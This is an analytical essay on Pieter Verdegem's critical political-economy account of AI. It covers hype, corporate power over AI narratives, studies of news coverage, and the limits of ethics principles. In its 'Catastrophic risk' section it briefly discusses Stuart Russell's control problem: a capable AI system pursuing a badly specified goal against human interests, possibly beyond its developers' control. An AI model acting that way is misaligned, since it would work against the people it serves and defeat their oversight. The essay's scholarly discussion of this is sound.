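# Pieter Verdegem's case for critical perspectives on AI

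## Verdegem's argument and where it comes from

Pieter Verdegem is a media scholar at the University of Westminster who studies the ownership and control of digital technology. He argues that people debating artificial intelligence (AI) overlook the most important question: who has the power to decide what kind of AI companies and governments build, and whom it serves. He made this case in the introduction to *AI for Everyone?* (2021), an essay collection he edited, and has since developed it in articles, a book chapter and a textbook.

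Verdegem earned his doctorate in communication sciences at Ghent University in Belgium. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden in 2011 and 2012 and an assistant professor at Ghent until 2016. He then moved to the University of Westminster, where he is now Reader (a senior rank just below professor) in Technology and Society. The university's page *Dr Pieter Verdegem* lists two main areas of research: the political economy of media and digital technology, and AI, data and their impact on society. His earlier work was more practical. Around 2010 he was studying why people take up new technology and how satisfied they are with online government services. By 2013 he had written a critical analysis of Swedish technology policy with Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist from whom he later took part of his account of power and ideology.

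Fuchs also edits the series in which the 2021 book appeared, Critical, Digital and Social Media Studies. The book is open access and has an introduction by Verdegem and fourteen chapters in three parts. "Humans vs. Machines" has four chapters on what AI is and how people will live with it. "Discourses and Myths About AI" has five, on the metaphors, policy papers and ethical frameworks through which people understand AI. The five chapters of "AI Power and Inequalities" include a study of Brazilians who do the hidden human work behind global AI platforms, and Lina Dencik's proposal that trade unions take up the governance of AI. The contributors differ in their politics. In the first chapter of the first part, Andreas Kaplan expects the state to set rules for the coexistence of people and machines, while in the last chapter of that part, Dan McQuillan proposes people's councils for AI.

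### The argument in five steps

Verdegem's introduction covers a lot of ground in some fifteen pages. He gives reasons for some of its steps and simply states others.

1. Hype surrounds AI. (Asserted.) Businesses expect growth from AI, governments hope for help with pandemics and climate change, and armies want automated weapons. Verdegem cites writers on each of these, but he offers no test for telling hype from a well-founded forecast.
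2. We should therefore ask who tells the story. (Partly argued.) Verdegem holds that stories about AI often start in corporate circles and that friendly media spread them. He brings no evidence for that claim, though he does give a theoretical reason to expect it, which he calls AI ideology: a picture of AI that serves dominant interests and makes alternatives hard to imagine.
3. AI policies and ethics guidelines omit power. (Argued, at the greatest length.) Verdegem goes through the strategies of China, the United States and several European countries, the European Union's guidelines, corporate programmes at Google and Microsoft, and the principles of professional and expert bodies. He finds descriptions of good AI, but little about who gets to decide on it. The documents are his own selection and he does not code or count their contents, so the verdict is one scholar's reading.
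4. A few organisations hold power over AI. (Argued, briefly.) Only a handful of companies have the data, the skilled staff and the computing power all at once, and services with more users gather more data, improve, and attract more users still. Verdegem takes this mechanism from other scholars and gives no figures for the AI market itself.
5. AI needs radical democratisation. (Mostly asserted.) "Radical" here means change at the root: a change in who decides about AI, so that it is accessible to, represents and benefits everyone. Verdegem calls this necessary, but he does not compare it with milder remedies such as competition law or stricter regulation.

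Verdegem's argument depends most on the step from concentrated power to democratisation, which facts alone cannot support. It also requires a value judgement, which Verdegem adopts from the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, that people should have a real say in decisions that affect their lives. Someone could accept everything he writes about the industry and still prefer a few well-regulated companies. The claim about hype matters less to the conclusion than its place at the start suggests, because the question of who controls AI becomes more pressing if AI turns out to be as important as its makers predict.

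### "Critical", power and the parts of AI

Verdegem takes his meaning of "critical" from Max Horkheimer, a leading figure of the Frankfurt School of German social theorists, and it is more specific than the everyday sense of "sceptical". Horkheimer distinguished critical theory from traditional theory by its concern with human emancipation. Critical theorists study domination in order to increase human freedom. By this standard, an engineer who shows that a facial recognition system makes mistakes has criticised the system but has not yet done critical theory. To do that, the engineer would also have to ask who had the power to install the system, whom it keeps in a weaker position, and how those people could change that. Because this kind of research has a goal from the start, its findings need evidence that people who do not share the goal can check.

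Verdegem takes his research questions from critical political economy, which he describes most fully in a later article, *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022). The wider field, the political economy of communication, goes back to the 1970s and to British scholars such as Graham Murdock and Peter Golding, who analysed media as commodities that capitalist economies produce. Its practitioners ask who makes decisions about media systems and who benefits from them. Critical political economists emphasise inequality. They study who owns and controls media and technology, how government policy relates to industry interests, and how these arrangements sustain inequality. They owe much to Marx, including their attention to commodification (turning things that people use or do into things for sale), but Verdegem does not treat the approach as purely Marxist. They also have a political purpose, which is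 to challenge the ideas that make capitalism seem legitimate.

Verdegem uses "power" to mean the capacity to influence what others do or believe, and what society looks like. He borrows the sociologist John Thompson's division of power into four forms.

| Form of power | Meaning | Place in Verdegem's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Preventing others from acting in a certain way | Named, but not applied to AI |
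| Economic | Accumulating resources for productive activity | Companies' hold on data, skilled staff and computing power |
| Political | Authority to coordinate people and their interaction | Who designs the categories that AI systems use |
| Symbolic | Making meaning and influencing what others do | AI ideology |

Coercive and political power fit less well than the others. Coercive power drops out of the analysis, which is odd in an essay that mentions an arms race over automated weapons in its first paragraph. Thompson's term "political power" concerns authority over people, but Verdegem extends it to the choice of categories inside a piece of software, which company staff often make without any public authority. He can defend the extension by arguing that such categories affect who gets included and represented.

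The last concept concerns AI itself. Verdegem follows Kate Crawford, a scholar of the politics of AI, in treating it as three things at once:

- Technical approaches, above all machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that human experts wrote.
- Social practices, meaning the classification systems that people devise and that AI systems then apply. Bias and discrimination come in here.
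- Industrial infrastructures, meaning the data sets, algorithms and computing power behind AI, to which few companies have full access.

This division lets Verdegem locate political power in the social practices and economic power in the infrastructures, both of which a purely technical definition would exclude. In the 2022 article he cautions that such a broad picture can distract from the concentration of power, and he uses political economy to return attention to it.

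One part of the 2021 account is out of date. Verdegem set aside machines with general abilities and focused on "narrow" AI, which he described as powerful but limited in its range of tasks. That description no longer fits the leading systems, which are single models that can write, program, translate and reason about images. Crawford's three parts still apply fairly well, since general models also depend on data, computing power and human decisions about categories.

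### Later work

The 2022 article extends the argument to what Verdegem calls AI capitalism and proposes the commons, resources that people hold and govern together, as an alternative. In 2023 he contributed "Critical AI Studies Meets Critical Political Economy" to the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, which opens the part on political economy. In 2024 he and Andrea Medrado published work on participatory action research, a method in which researchers investigate a problem together with the people it affects, and applied it to AI using what they call a South-North approach. His textbook *Understanding Data, Culture and Society* appeared in 2025. Most recently, Xiao and Verdegem combined political economy with cultural studies in *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities* (2025).

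In 2025 Verdegem also won a twelve-month fellowship with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* page lists the award as £94,286 and the project's title as "How AI impacts on public trust about information". The topics are how media companies use AI compared with how people think they use it, whether media workers accept or reject it, what skills audiences need, and how AI-generated information affects trust in news. Unlike Verdegem's other work, the project does not include ownership of AI among its topics, which may be because the host bodies helped to design the fellowships around their own priorities. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

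### Among other critical scholars of AI

Verdegem's emphasis on capitalism puts him in a minority even among critics of AI, if the best available count is right. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) measured how much attention such critics give to class and capitalism. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for items that paired a term for AI or data science with a critical term such as "feminism", "Marx", "racism" or "capitalism", or that mentioned "critical AI studies". The search returned 1,212 results. They then removed items that only used AI as a tool or treated it as purely technical, items they could not obtain in full, and items that were not in English. This left 300 articles, about 2.6 million words.

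The researchers used software to group the articles by vocabulary instead of reading them all closely. The software represented each article as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for articles that used similar words, and the researchers sorted the results into six groups. Two of the groups, with 95 articles between them, centred on capital, labour, value, power and surveillance. The researchers then compared how often various words occurred in those 95 articles and in the other 205.

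| Word or stem | Average per article, class and capitalism groups | Average per article, all others |
|---|---|---|
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

Ericson and colleagues conclude that work on class and capitalism forms a fairly distinct subgenre with its own Marxist vocabulary, whereas gender, race and colonialism are discussed more widely across the field. References to data feminism show the same divide. The term, or the 2020 book *Data Feminism* by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, appears in 33 of the other articles but only four of the 95. In a rougher check of AI research across the social sciences and humanities, just 330 of 49,254 items, or 0.7 percent, mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords.

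Several of the words the researchers counted were also words they had searched for, a circularity they acknowledge. They had also grouped the articles by vocabulary, so some difference between the columns was bound to appear. The counts are per article and aren't adjusted for length. The figures support the conclusion better for gender than for colonialism, since words beginning "coloni-" are about three times as common in the class and capitalism groups as elsewhere, much the same ratio as for Marx. The study does show fairly well that critics of AI who write about bias and fairness and those who write about capital and labour tend to be different people, writing in different terms.

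Verdegem's terms (commodification, monopoly, ideology, surplus value) belong with the 95. His introduction also touches on the dominance of white men in AI research and the near-absence of Africa and South America from the drafting of ethics guidelines, but he treats both as matters of unequal power. He differs, too, from critics who want to stop AI altogether. McQuillan, his contributor in 2021, later wrote *Resisting AI* (2022), which Ericson and colleagues summarise as arguing that any tactic that slows or sabotages AI is valid. Verdegem wants to redistribute control of the technology and keep its benefits.

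Ericson and colleagues see a risk that Marxist papers on AI develop concepts at the expense of evidence. That criticism could apply to Verdegem's introduction, which contains no data of its own. They would also like class analysis to connect with feminist and anti-racist work, and the framework that Xiao and Verdegem proposed a year later includes power relations "beyond class".

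## Whether talk about AI is hype that serves corporate interests

Verdegem starts from hype because he thinks the people who tell the story of AI also influence what companies build. His theory of AI ideology, which explains what corporate stories do to the people who hear them, comes from a 1992 article by the political scientist Bruce Berman.

Berman argued that AI's practical achievements could not fully explain why capitalist societies took such an interest in it. Firms were rebuilding themselves around microelectronics and information technology, and people had to fit into the new structures. Berman thought the idea of AI made this easier and muted resistance and social conflict. Verdegem emphasizes imagination. A clerk who sees automation as simply the next stage of progress, for example, has little reason to bargain over it.

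In the passage Verdegem quotes, Berman calls AI "a potential hegemonic principle within the sphere of formal organizations", where "hegemonic" means so widely accepted that it passes for common sense. Verdegem applies the idea to national strategies and public debate in general without explaining why it should hold outside formal organizations. AI ideology differs from ordinary hype because it doesn't need a false claim. An accurate forecast can discourage people from considering alternatives just as well as an exaggerated one.

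### Support from two other chapters

Benedetta Brevini, who wrote the book's chapter on European policy, looked for this process in the European Commission's two 2018 communications on AI, its White Paper of February 2020 and two reports by its High-Level Expert Group. She found three recurring myths. She takes "myth" from the French critic Roland Barthes, who used it for a belief so familiar that people no longer notice its politics.

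- AI will solve humanity's biggest problems. The Commission named chronic disease, traffic deaths, climate change and cybersecurity, and compared AI with the steam engine and electricity.
- AI is inevitable and urgent. Europe's industry, the Commission wrote, "cannot miss the train".
- AI will surpass human intelligence.

Brevini argues that these myths crowd out questions about who owns and controls AI. She also notes that the expert group had 23 members from industry, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

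Her evidence on urgency is good, but her evidence on superhuman intelligence is thin. It consists mainly of a passage in which the Commission said that trained algorithms classify objects more accurately than people "in more and more cases", a limited claim about one kind of task. She also describes the White Paper as a plan for legal requirements on high-risk uses, which the Commission would hardly have proposed if it really thought AI was beyond political control.

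Rainer Rehak traces exaggeration about AI to its vocabulary. Computer scientists use "learning", "recognition" and "decision" as technical terms, which does no harm among themselves. Journalists, managers and politicians then hear the words in their everyday sense and credit the machine with human understanding. This matters because people buy systems based on what they assume the systems can do. Rehak's best example is Tesla's "Autopilot", a bundle of aids such as lane assistance and cruise control. In 2018 a driver in California switched it on, stopped watching the road and hit a parked police car. Rehak thinks few drivers would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". He would replace "recognition" with "detection" and "decision" with "calculation", and drop "autonomy".

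Some of Verdegem's technical description was already wrong in 2021. He wrote that artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI, have hundreds or thousands of artificial neurons, each with tens or hundreds of connections. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, had 175 billion adjustable weights. Describing AI in more modest terms can therefore also mislead readers, if it leads them to expect too little.

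### Three meanings of hype

The word "hype" covers the different things that Brevini and Rehak criticise. It can mean three things, any of which could be true while the others are false: that people overstate what AI can do, that they overstate the good it will bring, or that those who profit from AI are the ones describing it.

| Claim | What would count against it | Verdegem's position in 2021 |
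|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities are overstated | Systems do what their makers said they would | Hardly argued. He calls AI powerful within a limited range of tasks |
| AI's benefits are overstated | The promised gains arrive and reach the people to whom they were promised | Partly argued. He finds company promises vague and expects concentrated power to increase inequality |
| Those who profit tell the story | Journalists and officials rely mainly on people with no stake in AI | Stated outright, without evidence |

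Verdegem switches between these senses of "hype" without saying so. On his first page he calls AI "the most recent hype", which suggests inflated expectations. Near the end he warns that "AI for everyone" could itself become a hype if technology giants take over the debate with their slogans, where the word means an empty phrase.

The claim about abilities has held up worst. Verdegem advised concentrating on narrow AI because experts had doubts about whether general AI was possible, or at least likely soon. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school pupils, and so reached the gold-medal standard. Google had an interest in publicizing the result, but the Olympiad's own graders marked the solutions.

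Few forecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold as soon as it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts thought a gold by 2025 was unlikely, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, gave it an even lower probability. Anyone who dismissed the prospect as hype in 2022 was wrong. But one contest is weak evidence of AI's general abilities, and individual products can still fall short of their names, as Tesla's did.

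Greater ability does not prove that AI will bring the promised benefits. Solving Olympiad problems does not in itself reduce emissions or traffic deaths, which also depend on laws, budgets and what people are willing to change. Verdegem uses the writer Evgeny Morozov's term "solutionism" for ignoring this and treating a complex social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer. He also complains that corporate programmes promising AI for the social good lack substance. The complaint is fair, but because the companies do not specify the benefits, nobody can show that they overstated them, and Verdegem does not try to.

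### Who tells the story

Verdegem could have cited better evidence for his claim that stories about AI start in corporate circles. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the individual sources identified, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. The coverage presented AI as a solution to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, but journalists seldom asked whether it was the best one.

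Rasmus Kleis Nielsen later discussed these figures alongside other research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nielsen reports that a Canadian team found much the same pattern, with few critical voices, and that a review of 30 studies found mostly positive evaluations of AI. Most of this work predates the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

A later study of three prominent US dailies gives a different picture. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that the tone was generally cautious and that the papers wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. This supports Verdegem's suspicion of corporate sources and suggests that journalists can correct for their influence by consulting other sources.

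The largest comparison covers twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024, plus 4,000 from the same outlets that contained the search terms but were not about AI. They had two language models state the moral of each story and judge its tone. Morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed were more common in North American stories, while morals about progress and cooperation were less common. They then estimated how likely an article was to be negative.

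| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI mostly reflects the negativity of North American news in general. Once they allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Their figures also give Verdegem some support, because even in North America, where the press was the most critical in the sample, stories about AI were slightly less negative than the comparison stories. However, agreement between the two models on which keywords mattered most was only low to moderate, and the study measured tone and message but did not count who spoke in the stories. It also included no British outlets, so it cannot show whether the 2018 pattern persists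 in Britain.

Industry set much of the agenda in the British press of 2018, but "supportive" poorly describes coverage in leading American papers since then. Verdegem's phrase also makes it sound as if the media just pass on what companies say. Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hype in Journalism*, trace hype partly to a technological elite's promises and partly to journalism's own norms and the digital systems through which news circulates. If they are right, changing who owns AI would remove only some of the causes of hype.

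### Objections from fellow critics

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel thinks that critics often help promote the companies they criticise. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about its product and presents its promises as threats. For example, a critic may warn about a firm's boast that it can steer people's behaviour, though neither has shown that it can. Verdegem is open to this charge in places. On his first page he lists mass unemployment and the end of humanity among the harms that researchers have "observed and/or predicted", without saying which have been observed or asking how likely any of them is. The charge has since lost some force because AI has advanced faster than experts expected in some fields, including mathematics. Vinsel's advice to check a claim before basing a criticism on it still holds.

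Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object from the other side. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, "a lie of exaggeration", and accept that there is plenty of it. But they think exposing it leaves the main problems untouched, because those problems come from what powerful people use AI for. For example, the US State Department uses AI to find and cancel the visas of people whose speech the department dislikes. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but they argue that this is hardly a failure for officials who want more deportations and less protest, because everyone becomes more careful when anyone could be targeted.

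Their argument about wages bears most directly on Verdegem. An employer can hold down pay if replacing workers with AI merely looks possible, even if the system can't do the job as well as a person, because workers can't ask for as much when there is a substitute for them. Companies also accept lower quality if the saving is large enough, as buyers of cheap furniture and fast fashion do. When an executive says that AI will soon take over a task, the claim advertises the company to investors and threatens its workers. Proving that the executive exaggerated may protect the investors, but by then the workers have already lowered their demands.

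Blix and Glimmer explain how AI could depress pay, but they offer no wage data to show whether it has. They also deny that language models think or plot. Their argument about wages doesn't depend on that denial, and it gets stronger as the models improve. It also usefully amends Berman's theory. In Berman's account, AI mutes resistance by narrowing what people can imagine, whereas the workers Blix and Glimmer describe may imagine alternatives and keep quiet because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Verdegem can easily accept this, since his main concern was always power, though it suggests that he gave hype too much prominence.

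### What audiences do with the story

A theory of ideology has to explain what people do with the messages they receive. Researchers in cultural studies have long objected that political economists establish who owns a newspaper and what interests the owner has, then assume that readers believe what they read. In the 1970s Stuart Hall, a founder of the field, argued that an audience may accept a message, adapt it to its own experience or reject it. Verdegem's introduction is open to this objection because he makes claims about what AI ideology does to people's imagination but gives no evidence from those people.

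Four years later he conceded much of the point. Xiao and Verdegem warn that political economy risks economic reductionism, or explaining everything by economic interests, while cultural studies risks celebrating what individuals do and overlooking the structures that limit them. They propose studying large technology companies' control of AI together with how people work out what AI means to them, form identities around it and sometimes resist it. Their framework has five parts: ownership and control, power relations beyond class, talk about AI, ethnography (close observation of how people live with the technology), and resistance and alternatives. *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass* (2026), from Westminster's Communication and Media Research Institute (CAMRI), lists hype under talk about AI.

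This answers the objection in principle, because it leaves researchers to find out what effect AI ideology has. They would still need a way to distinguish people who accept AI because they can't think of an alternative from people who have considered the alternatives and prefer AI. Without one, political economists can treat every contented user as a victim of ideology, and scholars of culture can interpret any complaint as resistance.

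### Catastrophic risk

Warnings that AI could destroy humanity complicate the claim that talk about AI is corporate hype, since companies' own leaders have issued some of them. Verdegem discusses this danger briefly and somewhat inconsistently. His list of concerns about AI begins with discrimination and inequality and ends with the possibility that AI contributes to the end of humanity, for which he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He then asks for a more nuanced debate than "doom and gloom" and sets general AI aside. Yet in explaining his principle that AI should benefit everyone, he accepts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the control problem, in which a capable machine with a badly specified goal may pursue it against our interests. Russell considers machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives.

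Russell is most concerned about the general and very capable machines that Verdegem left out. Verdegem accepts Russell's concern but postpones discussion of those machines, so he treats control mainly as a question of who directs the machine. His emphasis on power adds to Russell's definition, because the phrase "our objectives" hides a dispute about whose objectives count. But a democratically governed laboratory could also build a system it cannot control, and the 2021 argument does not address that case.

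Other critics, including Alex Hanna, Emily Bender and the editors of *Nature*, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and that this suits the industry. Verdegem does not make this claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts people. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

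Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this difference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a separate study that tested messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public and that risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

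These experiments count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or unemployment. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and the critics also worry about where governments and funders direct their limited time and money. A minister could remain just as concerned about biased software and still spend the year's budget on something else.

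## Whether ethics principles can govern AI

Verdegem calls AI ethics valuable but insufficient. He mainly means principle-based AI ethics, in which companies, governments and expert groups publish lists of values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, to guide AI development. He argues that these lists omit power and leave open who will enforce them. Several governments have since passed binding laws on AI, so part of his case can now be checked against events.

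### What Verdegem found in the documents

Verdegem discusses national strategies and ethics guidelines together, although the strategies set out what a government wants from AI and the guidelines set out what AI should be like.

| Document | Main content | Verdegem's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | World leadership in AI by 2030 | Mainly about growth and competition, with some concern for social stability |
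| American AI Initiative (2019) | Research, technical standards, a skilled workforce | Nationalist; civil liberties and privacy come second to American leadership |
| EU guidelines for "trustworthy AI" (2019) | AI should be lawful, ethical and robust; seven specific aims | The three headings are vague or self-evident, but the seven aims help |
| Google's and Microsoft's "AI for good" programmes | Projects on health, the environment and humanitarian aid | Too little substance; they serve the companies' social responsibility goals |
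| Codes of two professional bodies, the IEEE and the ACM | Human well-being, transparency, competence | More substance than the company programmes |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | 23 principles on research, values and long-term risks | Valid, but without a clear owner or means of enforcement |
| AI4People (2018) | Beneficence, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, explicability | Comprehensive and useful to policymakers, but with "gaps and flaws" |

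Four of AI4People's five principles come from medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, means that people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. Verdegem mentions gaps and flaws but doesn't specify them, apart from his general complaint that power is missing from all these ethics documents.

That complaint needs some qualification. Under the seventeenth principle of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "the power conferred by control of highly advanced AI systems" should respect and improve civic processes. Under the twenty-third, superintelligence should benefit all humanity and not just one state or organisation. Both principles cover how those who control such systems should behave, but neither addresses whether a few companies should control them. Verdegem is right if his complaint is about the second question.

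### Who backed Asilomar

Verdegem distrusts the Asilomar principles partly because, he writes, Google, Facebook and Apple backed the initiative. If he means that they paid for it, the organiser's own record contradicts him. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists five conference sponsors, none of them these companies: Elon Musk, Alexander Tamas, Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines.

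Google, Facebook and Apple all had people at the conference. Ray Kurzweil of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook gave talks, and Tom Gruber of Apple sat on a panel. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft belonged to the seven-member scientific organising committee. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that ran the conference, now refuses donations from large technology companies and AI developers, according to its *Finances* page, but this doesn't show what its policy was in 2017.

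How the organisers chose the principles probably mattered more than the sponsors did. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they compiled a draft, surveyed participants, revised the text in small groups and kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Under that rule, slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle. This favoured wording that hardly anyone would oppose, even if company staff did not act together, and a principle that named an enforcer would have been much harder to pass.

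Verdegem's worry about corporate involvement applies better to AI4People. He mentions that its partners included Facebook, Intel and Microsoft, but he doesn't criticize the initiative for this.

### Five objections

Verdegem first asks who writes the guidelines. He relies on *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which covers 84 documents. Of these, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. Private companies issued 19 documents, government agencies 18, and a federation of trade unions one.

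Jobin and colleagues' study also contains evidence that authorship affects content, though Verdegem does not use it. Proposals for audits to make AI more transparent came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents and solidarity in six. Power was not among the eleven principles they identified. However, their collection includes no document issued in China, so some of the missing countries may have produced guidelines that the search did not find.

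In a larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2022) examined 200 documents and reached similar conclusions. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, they found South America, Africa and Oceania underrepresented. Most of the documents offered no practical way to apply their principles and did not call for binding rules.

Verdegem next objects that companies change the technology faster than ethicists can write guidelines for it. He concedes that all policymaking has this problem. Democratic control of AI would have it too, because people need time to deliberate.

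He then turns to ethics washing, which means exaggerating one's commitment to ethics or offering ethics as a substitute for regulation. He points to Google's and Microsoft's programmes, but these are too vague to make good test cases. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons is a better one. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was developing software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, as Ben Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) recounts. After staff protested, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included the promise. It removed the promise in February 2025. The promise may well have restrained Google for several years, so it was not necessarily insincere, but the company could drop it without anyone else's consent.

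The fourth objection concerns critics inside companies. Timnit Gebru, known for her research on racial bias in facial recognition, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Verdegem reports that Google fired her after she accused it, in an internal email, of silencing marginalised voices. Managers had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached the reviewers too late.

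Verdegem's point holds on either account. Both sides agree that Google's managers decided whether its employees could put their names on the paper, and that the company ended Timnit Gebru's employment earlier than she had proposed. An ethics team in that position can only advise its employer.

Last, Verdegem objects that there is no clear way to turn principles into policy. Nobody has set out what a government should do once it has agreed that AI should be fair.

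### The defence of ethics

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, thinks critics of ethics washing often go too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argues that they confuse moral philosophy, a way of examining reasons, with the ethics boards and codes that companies set up. In the longer version of her article, she uses surveillance as an example. Someone may object to it because people who feel watched censor themselves, because the data can be used to harm them, or because secret monitoring fails to respect them as equals. The first objection might allow surveillance that helps people pursue worthwhile goals, the second requires limits on harm, and the third may require a ban.

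This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace ethics with an analysis of power. A legislator cannot choose among the three policies just by knowing that a few companies control surveillance. Verdegem also needs moral argument, because his case for democratisation rests on a value judgement. He is not guilty of ethics bashing, since he accepts that ethics helps us think about what a good society is. But nearly all his objections are to guidelines and the companies that use them. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues more generally that some critics judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another.

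Bietti also defends slowness as a useful corrective to an industry that prizes speed, and she warns that criticism centred on power can make it harder for people with different views to talk to each other. But she agrees with Verdegem about companies. Arguing from within moral philosophy, she concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong".

Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, worries instead that criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. But "our" could mean a person who types a question or the company that trained the model, and Verdegem's questions about power help distinguish them.

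Elizabeth Seger, who works on AI governance, makes the best case for lists of ethics principles. She agrees that principles are too general to determine what a developer should do, and that they should supplement binding rules. But she thinks critics overlook their effect on professional culture. In medicine, the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change the assumption that "doctor knows best". A doctor who believes in that principle will make sure that a patient understands a treatment, rather than do only the minimum that the consent rules require. Similarly, a principle such as inclusivity could make AI developers consider problems that they would miss if they thought only about efficiency.

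The comparison with medicine is also the weak point of Seger's argument. Doctors share the goal of their patients' health, and review boards and licensing bodies can act against them. AI developers work in fields from finance to warfare and mostly lack such institutions. Seger plausibly explains how principles could change a profession, but she does not show that they have changed AI development.

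In their chapter of the 2021 book, Angela Daly, Kate Devitt and Monique Mann want instead to repair AI ethics by making it address power. They propose four "Good Data" pillars: community, rights, usability and politics. They judge AI partly by whether it increases the power of marginalised people. This meets Verdegem's complaint about the content of ethics principles, but a company could publish the four pillars as easily as any other list.

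In a 2022 review of the book, Yanling Zhu praises the case studies but criticises the "lack of theorization on AI ethics and governance" and thinks the mechanisms of regulation deserved more space. The criticism also applies to Verdegem's introduction, where he complains that ethicists have no way to turn principles into policy but gives little detail about how his own democratic principles would lead to working institutions.

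### Whether a code changes decisions

Seger's argument depends on principles affecting how developers behave. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a simple version of this idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code Verdegem discusses. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They showed about half the participants a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text, and told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas, such as whether to write software that cheats an emissions test.

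The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either students or professionals. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that updating the code was still admirable, but the profession now had to ask what would promote ethical behaviour.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The samples were small, and the comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which may have narrowed the gap. In one situation about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50 percent of those who did not, but even this difference was not statistically significant. The study also measured only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues mention earlier experiments in other fields, of which six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and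 two found no effect.

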